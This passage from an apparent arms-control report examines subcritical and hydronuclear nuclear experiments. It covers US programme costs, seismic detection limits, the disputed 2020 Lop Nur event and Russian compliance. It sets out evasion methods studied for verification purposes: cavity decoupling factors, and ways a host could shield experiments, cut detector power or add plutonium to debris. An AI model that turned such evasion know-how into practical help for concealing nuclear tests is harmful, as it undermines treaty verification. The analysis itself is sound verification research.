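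The United States therefore lost less by giving up hydronuclear tests than the argument over them might suggest. Subcritical experiments have the same weakness, since they too must keep the plutonium from behaving as it does in a working weapon.

### The American programme since 1997

The Department of Energy designed the Nevada tunnels for hydronuclear tests and called them the Low-Yield Nuclear Experimental Research facility, later renamed U1a and then PULSE. It put them underground partly because a hydronuclear test might release more energy than planned. Jones and von Hippel pointed out that a safely subcritical shot carries no such risk, but the department wanted to use the tunnels anyway. This created a diplomatic problem, because satellite images show much the same activity at the surface whichever kind of experiment takes place below.

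The first 28 subcritical experiments, between 1997 and August 2014, came about seven months apart on average. The next six took almost ten years. *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) describes the last of these, held on 14 May 2024. The experiment, named Twin Peaks, was the first in a Livermore series called Nimble. A Livermore spokesperson had told Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, that the series should have begun in spring 2022, but the underground laboratory spent much of that year in standby.

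The second Nimble shot, Nob Hill, received much less publicity than Twin Peaks, which the agency announced within two days. Site officials said in December 2024 that the next experiment would follow in April 2025, but Exchange Monitor later reported that the last publicly known experiment was in May 2024. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), an annual review that helps set the fee of the contractor running Livermore, confirmed that Nob Hill was completed between October 2024 and September 2025. That brings the total to at least 35. Livermore had planned a third shot, Mission Hills, for the 2026 fiscal year.

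NNSA's previous head, Jill Hruby, announced in June 2023 that the agency would carry out subcritical experiments more often (ExecutiveGov, 2024). That will depend largely on two expensive new instruments for the tunnels.

### Scorpius and Zeus

Scorpius is an X-ray machine built around an electron accelerator 125 metres long. It will take a series of images of plutonium during an implosion, whereas Cygnus usually takes two. The accelerator draws its power from 984 units, and vendors had shipped 220 of them to Nevada by the end of September 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

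Zeus is a neutron source that will send a burst of neutrons into the compressed plutonium so that scientists can measure how quickly the chain reaction dies away. That rate will show how far below zero α stayed.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) put the cost of both instruments and the related construction at $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion, and NNSA said that it required them by 2030. By July 2026 GAO was listing about $3.3 billion for three projects:

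- **Scorpius itself:** $2.228 billion, with completion in the 2033 fiscal year.
- **New tunnels, power, cooling and control rooms:** $876 million, with completion in 2030.
- **Facilities for Zeus:** $233.2 million, with completion in 2030.

Scorpius accounts for most of the overrun. In 2022, NNSA approved its original plan to spend $1.8 billion and finish in May 2030. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), which covers this and other large NNSA projects, reports that the first Scorpius estimate left out some necessary work, including integrating and testing parts and storing equipment, and that some components then became more expensive. NNSA also asked for $125 million less for Scorpius in 2025 because it had higher priorities. The expected completion date slipped to January 2033. A review of the new budget, due in May 2025, was also delayed because resignations at Energy Department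 headquarters left too few reviewers.

The tunnelling did not go much better. The site contractor had little experience of large construction projects and overestimated how fast its crews would work. An argument over the fire extinguishing system then halted design work for four months. A committee approved the system in August 2023, but NNSA dropped it in April 2025. The cost of the tunnel work for Scorpius rose from $560 million to $830 million, and the work fell almost three years behind schedule.

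The administration has kept requesting money. In his *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), the head of NNSA asked Congress for $1.5 billion in 2027 for Assessment Science, the programme that includes both instruments. Exchange Monitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026) reports that Representative Susie Lee of Nevada complained in the same month that unstable funding could delay the tunnels and Zeus.

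### Russia and China

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues name the United States, Russia and China as the only countries that allegedly carry out subcritical experiments. Russia and China publish nothing comparable to the American budgets and audits, so outsiders cannot compare the number of experiments, the instruments or the results. The Russian fusion experiments from 1992 show that Russian designers had advanced techniques for explosive compression before the treaty existed, but they do not show what Russia has done with plutonium since.

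This lopsided record can mislead. The American programme looks the largest partly because Congress makes NNSA account for it.

### Are the experiments needed?

The laboratories first argue that a computer model may fit all the old test data and still be wrong when a part ages or a factory makes it differently. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) adds that a weapon has many interacting parts, whose combined behaviour can be hard to predict from experiments on each part alone. Its scientists therefore want experiments as close as possible to real conditions. The laboratory says that, without full-scale tests, subcritical experiments are its "only source of ground truth" on plutonium driven by explosives.

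When the Department of Energy announced the programme in 1995, it said it wanted to know how ageing plutonium would affect the reliability of warheads, and whether new ways of making plutonium parts would affect it too. The second question has become more pressing now that NNSA is preparing to make new pits in quantity. Livermore is designing the W87-1 warhead for the Sentinel missile, and every part of it will be newly manufactured.

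Jones and von Hippel doubted that the department had made its case, and in a 1996 article they asked for an independent panel to review the need for each experiment and for a study of whether scientists could do the work above ground. The department replied that JASON had already reviewed the need adequately, but agreed to have it study the alternatives. JASON's members were outside scientists with the necessary clearances, so this was a real check, but a narrower one than Jones and von Hippel wanted. Congress cannot tell from a general endorsement of the programme whether a particular shot is worth its cost.

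The record since then gives the sceptics some support. Only six subcritical experiments took place in the ten years to May 2024, yet the laboratories still assessed the stockpile every year and no fault led to a nuclear test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory finished the thirtieth annual cycle in 2025, using laser experiments, studies of ageing and detailed computer simulations. But the laboratories may not be able to do without subcritical experiments permanently, because each assessment also relies on data from earlier shots.

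The timetable for Scorpius raises a similar doubt. Livermore plans to complete the first W87-1 in fiscal year 2033, and NNSA expects to finish Scorpius in January 2033. Unless the warhead is also delayed, its designers will have settled nearly everything before Scorpius first images plutonium. Scorpius could help with later warheads and with monitoring the W87-1 in service, but it can hardly be essential to the initial certification.

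Supporters also argue that subcritical experiments help preserve the testing moratorium, because laboratories that can answer their questions this way have less reason to ask a president for a nuclear test. Marvin Adams, then in charge of NNSA's weapons programmes, said that on technical grounds "we can get the information we need staying subcritical", according to Defense Daily's *For Science, Keep It Subcritical, NNSA Defense Programs Head Says*. In May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also saw no need for explosive testing, as Salem (2026) reported in *Wright*, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could order a test for other reasons. These officials run the programme and have an interest in praising it. But weapons laboratories have usually argued for more freedom to test, so their statements that they don't need it carry some weight.

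The United States' need for subcritical experiments depends on what it does with its warheads. If it kept the old designs and copied the original parts closely, the laboratories would have fewer differences to investigate, and the case for a $3.3 billion investment would be weaker. It has chosen instead to replace parts, materials and whole warheads. Williams told Congress that NNSA will "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and will concentrate on producing weapons. Each change to a warhead raises new questions about plutonium and explosives, and subcritical experiments are the closest the laboratories can legally come to answering them.

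## Can outsiders tell a permitted experiment from a forbidden one?

Outsiders cannot tell them apart from a distance. In favourable conditions, seismic stations can detect an underground explosion equivalent to a few tons of TNT, but the yields of a permitted experiment and a forbidden one may differ by the equivalent of less than a gram. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2025) told a CTBTO conference that the International Monitoring System (IMS) cannot detect very low-yield tests, let alone distinguish supercritical ones from subcritical ones. Instruments beside the experiment could detect a nuclear yield above roughly a gram of TNT equivalent, though some forbidden experiments release less than that.

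### How small a test can the network catch?

The IMS relies mainly on seismic stations to find underground tests. Some are arrays, groups of seismometers whose recordings a computer adds together to bring out faint signals. In theory, an array of 16 instruments can detect a signal four times weaker than a single instrument can (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*), but the gain is smaller in practice.

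Published figures for the smallest test the network can catch range from one kiloton down to a few tons. Some are for detecting a tremor and others are for identifying its cause, which takes a clearer signal. The CTBTO (2026) says the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test at about 500 tons or more. Eleven days earlier, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, had used the word "detecting" for the same figure, which made the network sound less sensitive than it is.

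The commonly quoted detection limit of 100 tons comes from a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues cite it as a worldwide limit. But Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, says the study applied it only to hard rock in many parts of the world and gave one kiloton for all environments. Stations can detect smaller explosions at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two experts from a Livermore research centre who put the limit at such sites at a few tons.

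| Yield (TNT equivalent) | What distant monitoring can do if nobody muffles the explosion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Detect and identify a test in any environment | Ford |
| 500 tons | Identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test | CTBTO |
| 100 tons | Detect and identify a test in hard rock in many regions | Ford |
| 10 tons or less | Detect a test at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site | Ford |
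| A few tons or less | Detect a new explosion at a site with recordings of past tests | Liang |
| Below 1 ton | Nothing, by an often-cited estimate | de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues |

To identify an explosion, seismologists compare two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, called P-waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, or S-waves. According to the Seismological Society of America, researchers at Livermore used the ratio between the two to distinguish North Korea's 2017 nuclear test from the later collapse of its cavity and from several small earthquakes. The comparison can also clear a country of suspicion. After a magnitude 4.8 event near China's test site in February 2022, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found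 that the event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

Outsiders could not tell from even a perfect seismic record whether an explosion was nuclear, because seismographs respond to the energy that reaches the rock, whether it came from fission or from chemical explosive. Jones and von Hippel modelled an experiment with 25 kg of high explosive around the plutonium. A hydronuclear yield of 1.8 kg would add at most about 7 percent to the blast's energy, and an outsider who did not know the exact size of the charge could not detect that increase. Satellites cannot distinguish the two kinds of experiment either, because the preparations above ground look alike.

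### How decoupling hides an explosion

A state can make its test look smaller by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tight against the rock, which takes much of the shock directly. In a cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, so the surrounding rock moves less.

How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on the geology and the cavity's shape. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. A 2012 National Academies study that Liang cites gives a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. Long cavities such as tunnels are easier to dig than spherical ones but less effective. Kitov puts their factor at 5 to 10, based on Soviet experiments with chemical explosives.

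Decoupling also has practical difficulties. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and the tester has to dispose of the excavated rock, which satellites may photograph. Radioactive gas can leak through cracks and reveal the test even if seismographs don't detect it. Salt seals such leaks better than hard rock. The tester also cannot be sure in advance how strongly the cavity will muffle the blast, which the 2012 study described as a difficult technical problem in itself.

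### The charge that China tested at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. He said China had also been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had voiced concerns since 2019 about Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang, but Liang calls DiNanno's statement the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

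DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details on 17 February. An IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He estimated that the signal matched either a 10-ton nuclear explosion in close contact with hard rock or 5 tons of conventional explosive, so by his estimate the explosion could have had no nuclear yield.

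China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. DiNanno had brought up President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" just before accusing China, so China's suspicion was understandable, but it isn't evidence about what happened in 2020.

Floyd said on 6 February that the network detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February he reported that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from its data alone. The two statements do not contradict each other, because an analyst can detect a tremor without identifying its cause. But the first gave many readers the impression that the network had recorded nothing.

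Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that the 12-second interval could point to an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or to two earthquakes. Floyd's positions for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart. If they are accurate, the second event could not be the collapse of a cavity left by the first. However, the positions may be badly off because the signals were so weak.

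#### What independent analysts found

NPR (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at Middlebury College, found no signature of a test near the site in public seismic data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as in an explosion. But NORSAR could not fix the location precisely, and it warned that a natural earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

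Kitov searched the IMS data again with a more sensitive method. Standard processing looks for a sudden rise in the energy of the ground motion, while Kitov compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 known events in the area, because two events near each other produce similar waves at the same station. He found 30 probable events between 21 and 23 June 2020, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin lists only one event for those three days, an earthquake of magnitude 3.87 more than an hour after the alleged test.

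Most of the 30 events occurred within the same nine hours of the day and clustered in places with known activity, which suggests they came from mining and other industry. Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear test, and no analyst has yet reviewed what the program found. His work mainly shows how many events the routine bulletin leaves out. In this region, the bulletin is incomplete below about magnitude 4.0, and a magnitude 2.75 event produces waves about 18 times smaller than those from a magnitude 4.0 event.

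Satellite images did not settle the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site, or tested in that tunnel without leaving marks on the surface. China has dug new tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur since then. It probably runs subcritical experiments there, as Arms Control Wonk (2009) argued, so activity at the site is weak evidence of forbidden work.

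#### How large could the explosion have been?

If Yeaw's estimate of 10 tons for an unmuffled nuclear explosion is right, the decoupling factors give a range of possible yields:

| Where the device exploded | Reduction factor | Yield that would look like 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| In close contact with hard rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| In a tunnel | 5–10 | 50–100 tons |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 200–400 tons |
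| In a large cavity in salt | 70 | 700 tons |

Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But according to Liang, China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, so the last row is unlikely unless China dug somewhere new. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, gave NPR a similar range, from tens of tons to perhaps a kiloton.

The signal could also have been unrelated to nuclear weapons. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced it. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, adds that the United States might have mistaken a subcritical experiment for a nuclear test. That is harder to believe, because the 25 kg of explosive in Jones and von Hippel's model is 1/200 of Yeaw's 5 tons.

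In January 1996, some American officials suspected that a magnitude 2.5 tremor near Novaya Zemlya was a Russian nuclear test, until seismologists located it under the sea and identified it as an earthquake.

Ford, who held DiNanno's post in the first Trump administration, finds the American charge highly credible. He argues that officials who knew of Chinese preparations must have had intelligence besides the seismic data. He also recalls that a 2020 State Department report criticised China for frequently blocking the flow of data from its own IMS stations. Ford may well be right that secret evidence exists, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it does. The public evidence supports only a small event near Lop Nur that was somewhat more like an explosion than an earthquake, and does not establish that it was a nuclear test.

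China could help clear this up. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration must have recordings from much closer stations, and proposed encouraging China to share them. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also visit the site and look for hidden cavities by measuring gravity and the electrical resistance of the ground. They might find that China had dug a suitable chamber, but that would not show what had exploded in it.

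### The Nevada explosion of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to improve its ability to detect decoupled nuclear tests. NNSA (2026) linked the experiment directly to Lop Nur, saying the United States had determined that China conducted such a test there.

The researchers surrounded the explosion with seismometers, accelerometers, and infrasound and electromagnetic sensors. They also released radiotracers, small amounts of radioactive material traceable with samplers. Seismic readings can improve estimates of how much a given space muffles a blast, and tracers can show how gas escapes through the rock. NNSA plans to use the data to check its computer models and refine its detection algorithms.

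Better models could narrow the range of yields that fit a signal like the one from Makanchi. Aircraft crews and ground stations could also use them to decide when and where to look for leaking gas, which is much stronger evidence than a tremor because only a nuclear reaction produces certain radioactive isotopes. But a chemical explosion in Nevada cannot establish what exploded in China six years earlier, because the geology differs and the Makanchi recording is weak.

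It also won't help much with experiments at the edge of the zero-yield standard. An explosion of 10 tons releases more than 5,000 times as much energy as the largest hydronuclear test under the American definition. According to Ford, the Soviet Union had steel vessels that could contain a blast of up to 50 kg of TNT, counting nuclear and chemical energy together. Such a vessel could easily contain a hydronuclear test. To judge experiments this small, inspectors would have to measure radiation inside the tunnel.

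### Measuring the flash of radiation

Fission instantly releases neutrons and gamma rays, and their number indicates the nuclear yield. But every 10 centimetres or so of rock cuts this radiation to roughly a third, so a detector at the surface would record nothing.

Jones and von Hippel calculate that a hydronuclear test with a yield equivalent to 1.8 kg of TNT would send about 600 billion neutrons and as many gamma rays through each square centimetre two metres away. A subcritical experiment with a commercial neutron generator would send fewer than 40 of each, even on their most generous assumptions.

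They proposed measuring this with a block of plastic that glows for about a billionth of a second when radiation hits it. A photomultiplier, a very sensitive light detector, turns the glow into an electric current. The gamma rays arrive too close together to count one by one, but the total current shows how much energy reached the plastic. Inspectors would need several detectors of different sensitivity to cover yields from a tenth of a microgram to 10 grams.

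The host country might try to cheat, especially if its own staff were the last to leave the chamber. Jones and von Hippel considered four ways to do it:

- **Cutting the power or faking the signal.** A battery device could record any power cut, and a test pulse every tenth of a second would reveal a broken connection.
- **Moving the detector or the experiment.** A rigid pipe could hold the detector in place. Checking the position of the experiment is harder, but seismometers in the corridor might locate the explosion.
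- **Destroying the detector just before the shot.** Inspectors could put it in a steel pipe, or leave a piece of film or metal foil that records radiation and recover it afterwards.
- **Shielding the experiment.** A wall of suitable material between the plutonium and the detector would absorb much of the radiation.

Shielding was the biggest concern. The plastic responds to both neutrons and gamma rays, so a cheater has to block both, and materials that stop one often let the other through. Half a metre of lithium hydride cuts the energy carried by neutrons by a factor of about 8,000, but cuts the energy carried by gamma rays by a factor of only 3. Lead is normally an excellent gamma-ray shield, but neutrons striking it produce new gamma rays. A mixture of steel, water and boron did best overall, reducing neutron energy by a factor of 800 and gamma-ray energy by a factor of 1,700.

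To make a 1.8 kg test look subcritical, a shield would have to reduce the radiation by a factor of about ten billion, and none of these comes close. Jones and von Hippel thought a carefully layered shield might reduce it by a factor of a million, which would be enough to hide a one-gram test. They concluded that detectors could reliably rule out yields of more than a few grams, but not smaller violations.

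Fusion experiments complicate the check because an implosion of deuterium and tritium produces so many neutrons that a well-shielded hydronuclear test could be mistaken for one. Inspectors would also have to look for fission products, the radioactive atoms left when plutonium splits. One of them, iodine-131, emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy and loses half its activity in eight days. Jones and von Hippel estimated that, a day after a shot with a fission yield of one milligram, a detector could find iodine-131 within about 17 minutes of counting. A pure fusion experiment leaves no fission products, but fusion inside a plutonium shell does, so inspectors would have to measure the amount of fission as well as detect it.

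### Reading the debris

Inspectors can also check for fission products after the shot, because the debris stays in the steel vessel and emits gamma rays for months. Some of these rays pass through the vessel wall to a detector outside, which records their energy spectrum. Each isotope produces peaks at its own energies.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues work with the ratio between a fission product's peak and a peak from plutonium-239. Using a ratio largely removes the problem that nobody knows how the debris is spread around the vessel. In simplified form,

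R = C · S · D · (r₀ + b · Y/m)

*R* is the measured ratio and *Y* is the yield. *C* and *b* are known nuclear constants. *S* describes how differently the vessel absorbs the two gamma rays, *D* describes how far the fission product has decayed since the shot, *r₀* is how much of that product had built up in the plutonium before the shot, and *m* is the mass of plutonium. If inspectors knew every other value, they could easily calculate *Y*. But the host might not share those values, and might regard the mass of plutonium as secret.

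The team therefore trained machine learning models to estimate the yield without that information. It simulated 1.32 million combinations of yield, plutonium mass, vessel thickness, storage conditions and time since the shot. For each combination, it generated spectra at five counting times, with ten random-noise versions of each, for a total of 66 million spectra. The team calculated 82 peak ratios from each spectrum. It set a ratio to zero when the fission product was too faint to detect, and discarded the whole spectrum when the plutonium peak was too faint.

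Of six methods, XGBoost worked best. It builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The team gave it two tasks:

- **Deciding whether a yield exceeds a threshold.** With the threshold at 1 kg of TNT, the model was right more than 95 percent of the time even for yields only 100 grams away. It did less well at 10 kg, where it flagged 13 percent of permitted 9 kg shots as violations but passed only 2 percent of 13 kg shots.
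- **Estimating the yield itself.** Between 1 gram and 100 kg the average error was 12.4 percent, for measurements taken from a month to a year after the shot.

The models were most accurate for yields between about 100 grams and 1 kg. Smaller yields leave too few fission products, particularly after a long delay. Larger yields leave so many that they hide the plutonium peak for the first months, so inspectors may get a better reading by waiting.

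These results are impressive, but the error rates come from tests on the same kind of simulated spectra that the models were trained on. They show that the ratios contain enough information to recover the yield in simulations. A real tunnel may differ in ways that the team left out. The simulations spread the debris evenly over the vessel wall, used one composition of plutonium, and assumed that at least a year had passed between separating the plutonium and firing the shot. The models also did badly when the team tested them on conditions outside their training range, so they might do badly on real debris too. No country is likely to hand over spectra from very low-yield tests to train them on.

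The simulations also assume that nobody tampers with the evidence. For example, a host could add plutonium to the vessel after the shot, which would lower every ratio and make the yield look smaller. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or early access to rule this out.

### Why a known yield may not settle the question

The more fundamental difficulty is that the zero-yield standard limits criticality, which debris doesn't directly show. An experiment is supercritical while α, the growth rate of the neutron population, is above zero. A brief supercritical period affects the gamma spectrum only by changing the number of fissions, and a subcritical experiment with a strong neutron source can produce as many fissions as a small supercritical one.

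De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues calculate that a subcritical experiment can release no more than the energy of a few tens of grams of TNT, so any experiment with a higher yield must have gone supercritical. Below that limit, inspectors would need to know how many neutrons started the reaction and how the plutonium was arranged. The team thinks this information could narrow the possible range of α, but perhaps not enough to show whether the experiment complied.

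It suggests that governments consider banning yields above a small agreed threshold instead. Inspectors could check such a rule directly, and they would need only a yes or no from the model, which a host may find easier to accept than disclosing the yield. The team is fairly confident that under a limit of around 1 gram, very low-yield tests would not help a country with little nuclear weapons experience to design new warheads. It is unsure how much the same limit would restrain the established nuclear powers. A limit in milligrams might restrain them more but would be harder to verify.

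Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a far higher limit. If the United States insists on testing, they write, the nuclear powers might permit monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons. They concede that this would weaken the norm against testing. It would also allow tests that advance weapons research, since the 2012 National Academies study found that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help a country develop improved designs. The Pentagon wanted the same 500-ton limit in 1995.

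A threshold of one gram avoids that problem but has others. It would legalise supercritical experiments, which governments have described as forbidden for three decades. The CTBTO's advisory Group of Eminent Persons stressed that all signatories share the zero-yield reading (CTBTO, 2019). Reopening it could lead each nuclear power to ask for the threshold that suits its laboratories, as happened in the private talks. A state working close to the limit might also exceed it by accident. In 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C had an unexpected yield of 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

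Governments could get much of the benefit without changing the ban by keeping supercritical experiments illegal at any yield and separately agreeing on a threshold yield above which inspectors would presume a violation. If the threshold were a few tens of grams, the presumption would rest on physics alone. A one-gram threshold would catch more cheating, but a state with an unusually strong neutron source might have to show that its experiment had stayed subcritical. Violations below the threshold would still be illegal but would probably go undetected. Either threshold would require letting inspectors into the tunnels, and while the treaty is not in force, the nuclear powers would have to agree to that among themselves.

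## Have Russia and the United States secretly carried out very small nuclear tests?

Russia probably ran hydronuclear tests in 1994 and 1995, during its own testing moratorium, and it may have continued after signing the CTBT in 1996. The United States has publicly accused it of this since 2019 but has not published its evidence. No public evidence suggests that the United States has run such a test since 1992, but no outsider has measured an American experiment to confirm this.

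### Two tremors near Novaya Zemlya

The first suspicion concerned the tremor of January 1996, which seismologists traced to an undersea earthquake. That March, after a Western press report of a secret test, Russia's atomic energy ministry said it knew of none and added that keeping the moratorium was the president's business. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, sees "no clear Russian denial" in this reply. But the CIA analysts who reported it headed their note "Russians Deny Nuclear Test Took Place", a heading that appears in the footnotes to Schneider's own earlier article in The National Interest, *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?* (2019).

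Mark Schneider is a former Pentagon official who works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and wants the United States to resume testing. His two articles bring together much of the public case against Russia, so it matters how carefully he uses his sources.

The second alarm concerned an event on 16 August 1997. Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programmes, said something "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the Russian test site. Seismologists later placed the event under the Kara Sea and concluded that it was probably another earthquake. In 2025, Schneider still listed Alewine's description as evidence without mentioning the later finding.

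Neither finding clears Russia of hydronuclear tests, which release far too little energy to cause tremors like these.

### What Russians have said about their own experiments

Russian officials and weapon scientists have provided better evidence themselves. Schneider quotes these remarks:

| Date | Speaker | What he said | Does it point to a test after 1996? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Lev Ryabev, atomic energy ministry | "Subcritical" experiments can release about 0.1 gram of TNT equivalent | Not necessarily |
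| April 1999 | Viktor Mikhailov, first deputy atomic energy minister | Russia would run hydronuclear experiments with "practically no release of nuclear energy" | It announces a plan |
| 2000 | V. A. Logachev and other weapon designers | "Numerous" hydrodynamic and hydronuclear experiments had taken place at Novaya Zemlya since 1994 | Unclear, since some or all may predate the treaty |
| November 2003 | Georgy Rykovanov, head of the Chelyabinsk weapons laboratory | Russia was running hydronuclear experiments too small to detect | Yes |
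| January 2011 | Vladimir Belous, retired major general | A series in 1994–1995 had a total yield of 10 kg | No |

Rykovanov's remark is the most serious because he ran a weapons laboratory and was speaking to his hosts at Livermore, who knew exactly what "hydronuclear" meant. But the public knows of it only second-hand, through a report from Schneider's own institute.

Ryabev's remark is weaker evidence than Schneider believes. Schneider argues that a release of 0.1 gram turns a "subcritical" experiment into a hydronuclear test. That release is about a million times the limit Jones and von Hippel calculated for an experiment using an ordinary neutron generator. But with a much stronger neutron source, plutonium can release a few tens of grams and remain subcritical. Russian scientists were already using explosives to produce fusion neutrons in 1992.

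Belous added that hydronuclear tests now count as contrary to the treaty, because "a nuclear explosion, albeit a small one" still takes place. Schneider included that sentence in 2019 but left it out in 2025. The sentence weakens his case, because it shows a Russian military expert reading the treaty as the United States does.

The word "hydronuclear" may also cover larger explosions in Russia than in the United States. According to the Sarov laboratory's history of its 89 Soviet experiments, most had yields below 100 kg, but the American limit is 1.8 kg. Schneider infers that Russia counts an explosion as a nuclear test only if it yields about one ton or more. If he is right, a Russian official could deny nuclear testing in good faith while Russian laboratories were violating the American standard.

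Mikhailov, who had been minister for most of the 1990s, wanted the treaty to allow hydronuclear experiments. According to a declassified CIA report, he and other officials said they were considering such experiments to continue warhead research "within the limits" of the ban. Another CIA report describes an article in which he called them far more useful than subcritical experiments. The CIA removed its main conclusions before releasing the documents. Schneider argues that its analysts would not have written at length about a non-existent issue. The released text shows that Russian officials wanted these experiments, but not that they carried any out.

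### The American charge of 2019

For two decades, suspicions of secret tests appeared mostly in leaks and expert reports. American newspapers reported in 2001 and 2002 that some intelligence analysts believed Russia was setting off tiny nuclear explosions. The bipartisan strategic posture commission wrote in 2009 that "apparently" Russia, and possibly China, was conducting low-yield tests.

On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said publicly at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. He added that Russia's approach to testing had helped it develop new warheads.

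The agency issued a firmer statement on 13 June, saying the US government had assessed that Russia "has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield" (quoted in von Hippel 2020, *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*). The administration would say only that these tests took place after Russia signed the treaty in 1996.

The June statement drops the word "probably" but does not mention criticality, which determines whether an experiment breaks the standard. Even a subcritical experiment releases a little nuclear energy. American officials usually don't count that energy as yield, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) also describes subcritical experiments as producing no nuclear yield. If the DIA used "yield" in this sense, it was accusing Russia of supercritical tests. Taken literally, its statement would also describe experiments that the United States conducts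 openly.

Russia called the accusation unfounded. The state news agency TASS adds that the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission confirmed Russia's compliance. But the commission's monitoring network cannot detect explosions this small, so the commission can report only that it found nothing, which does not confirm compliance.

### How the compliance reports changed

The State Department reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. The 2020 report compared Russia's conduct with Russia's own testing moratorium, using the American definition of zero yield. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020) explains that the report did not assess compliance with the CTBT, because the United States has not ratified it.

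The wording has changed repeatedly. Sputnik's *State Dept. Claims Russia May Have Conducted Nuclear Weapons-Related Tests* (2019) quotes the August 2019 edition, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* describes the 2021 edition, and the Hoover Institution quotes the April 2025 edition.

| Edition | What the State Department wrote about Russia | Reported by |
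|---|---|---|
| 2019 | It "probably conducted nuclear weapons-related tests" at Novaya Zemlya at some time from 1995 to 2018 | Sputnik |
| 2020 | It conducted "experiments that have created nuclear yield" | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2021 | Its activities remained inconsistent with zero yield | Arms Control Association |
| 2022 | Some activities since 1996 "have demonstrated a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard" | Schneider |
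| 2024 | The United States "remains concerned" about Russian and Chinese adherence | Schneider |
| 2025 | There were "no new adherence issues" on testing moratoria | Hoover Institution |

Between 2019 and 2020 the department became more certain that something had happened but described it more mildly, dropping "probably" and changing "tests" to "experiments". It also admitted in 2020 that it did not know "how many, if any" supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. Critics emphasized "if any", but the caveat applies only to that year. In the same report, the department still maintained that some Russian activities since 1996 had violated the standard.

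It also changed how it described the standard. In 2020 it accused Russia of failing to meet "the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. By 2022 it wrote of "the zero-yield standard", as though Russia had accepted it too.

In the 2022 edition, the department also wrote that Russia's experiments had improved its weapons "regardless of whether" the experiments met the standard. By the department's own account, then, improved Russian warheads are not in themselves evidence of illegal tests.

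In 2019 and 2020 the department also raised a separate legal concern under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which is in force and requires Russia to give notice of certain tests. If Russian experiments released nuclear energy from the canister that held the explosive, Russia might have had to declare them. This concern avoids the dispute over what the CTBT means, but it depends on the same secret information, and the department put the details in classified annexes.

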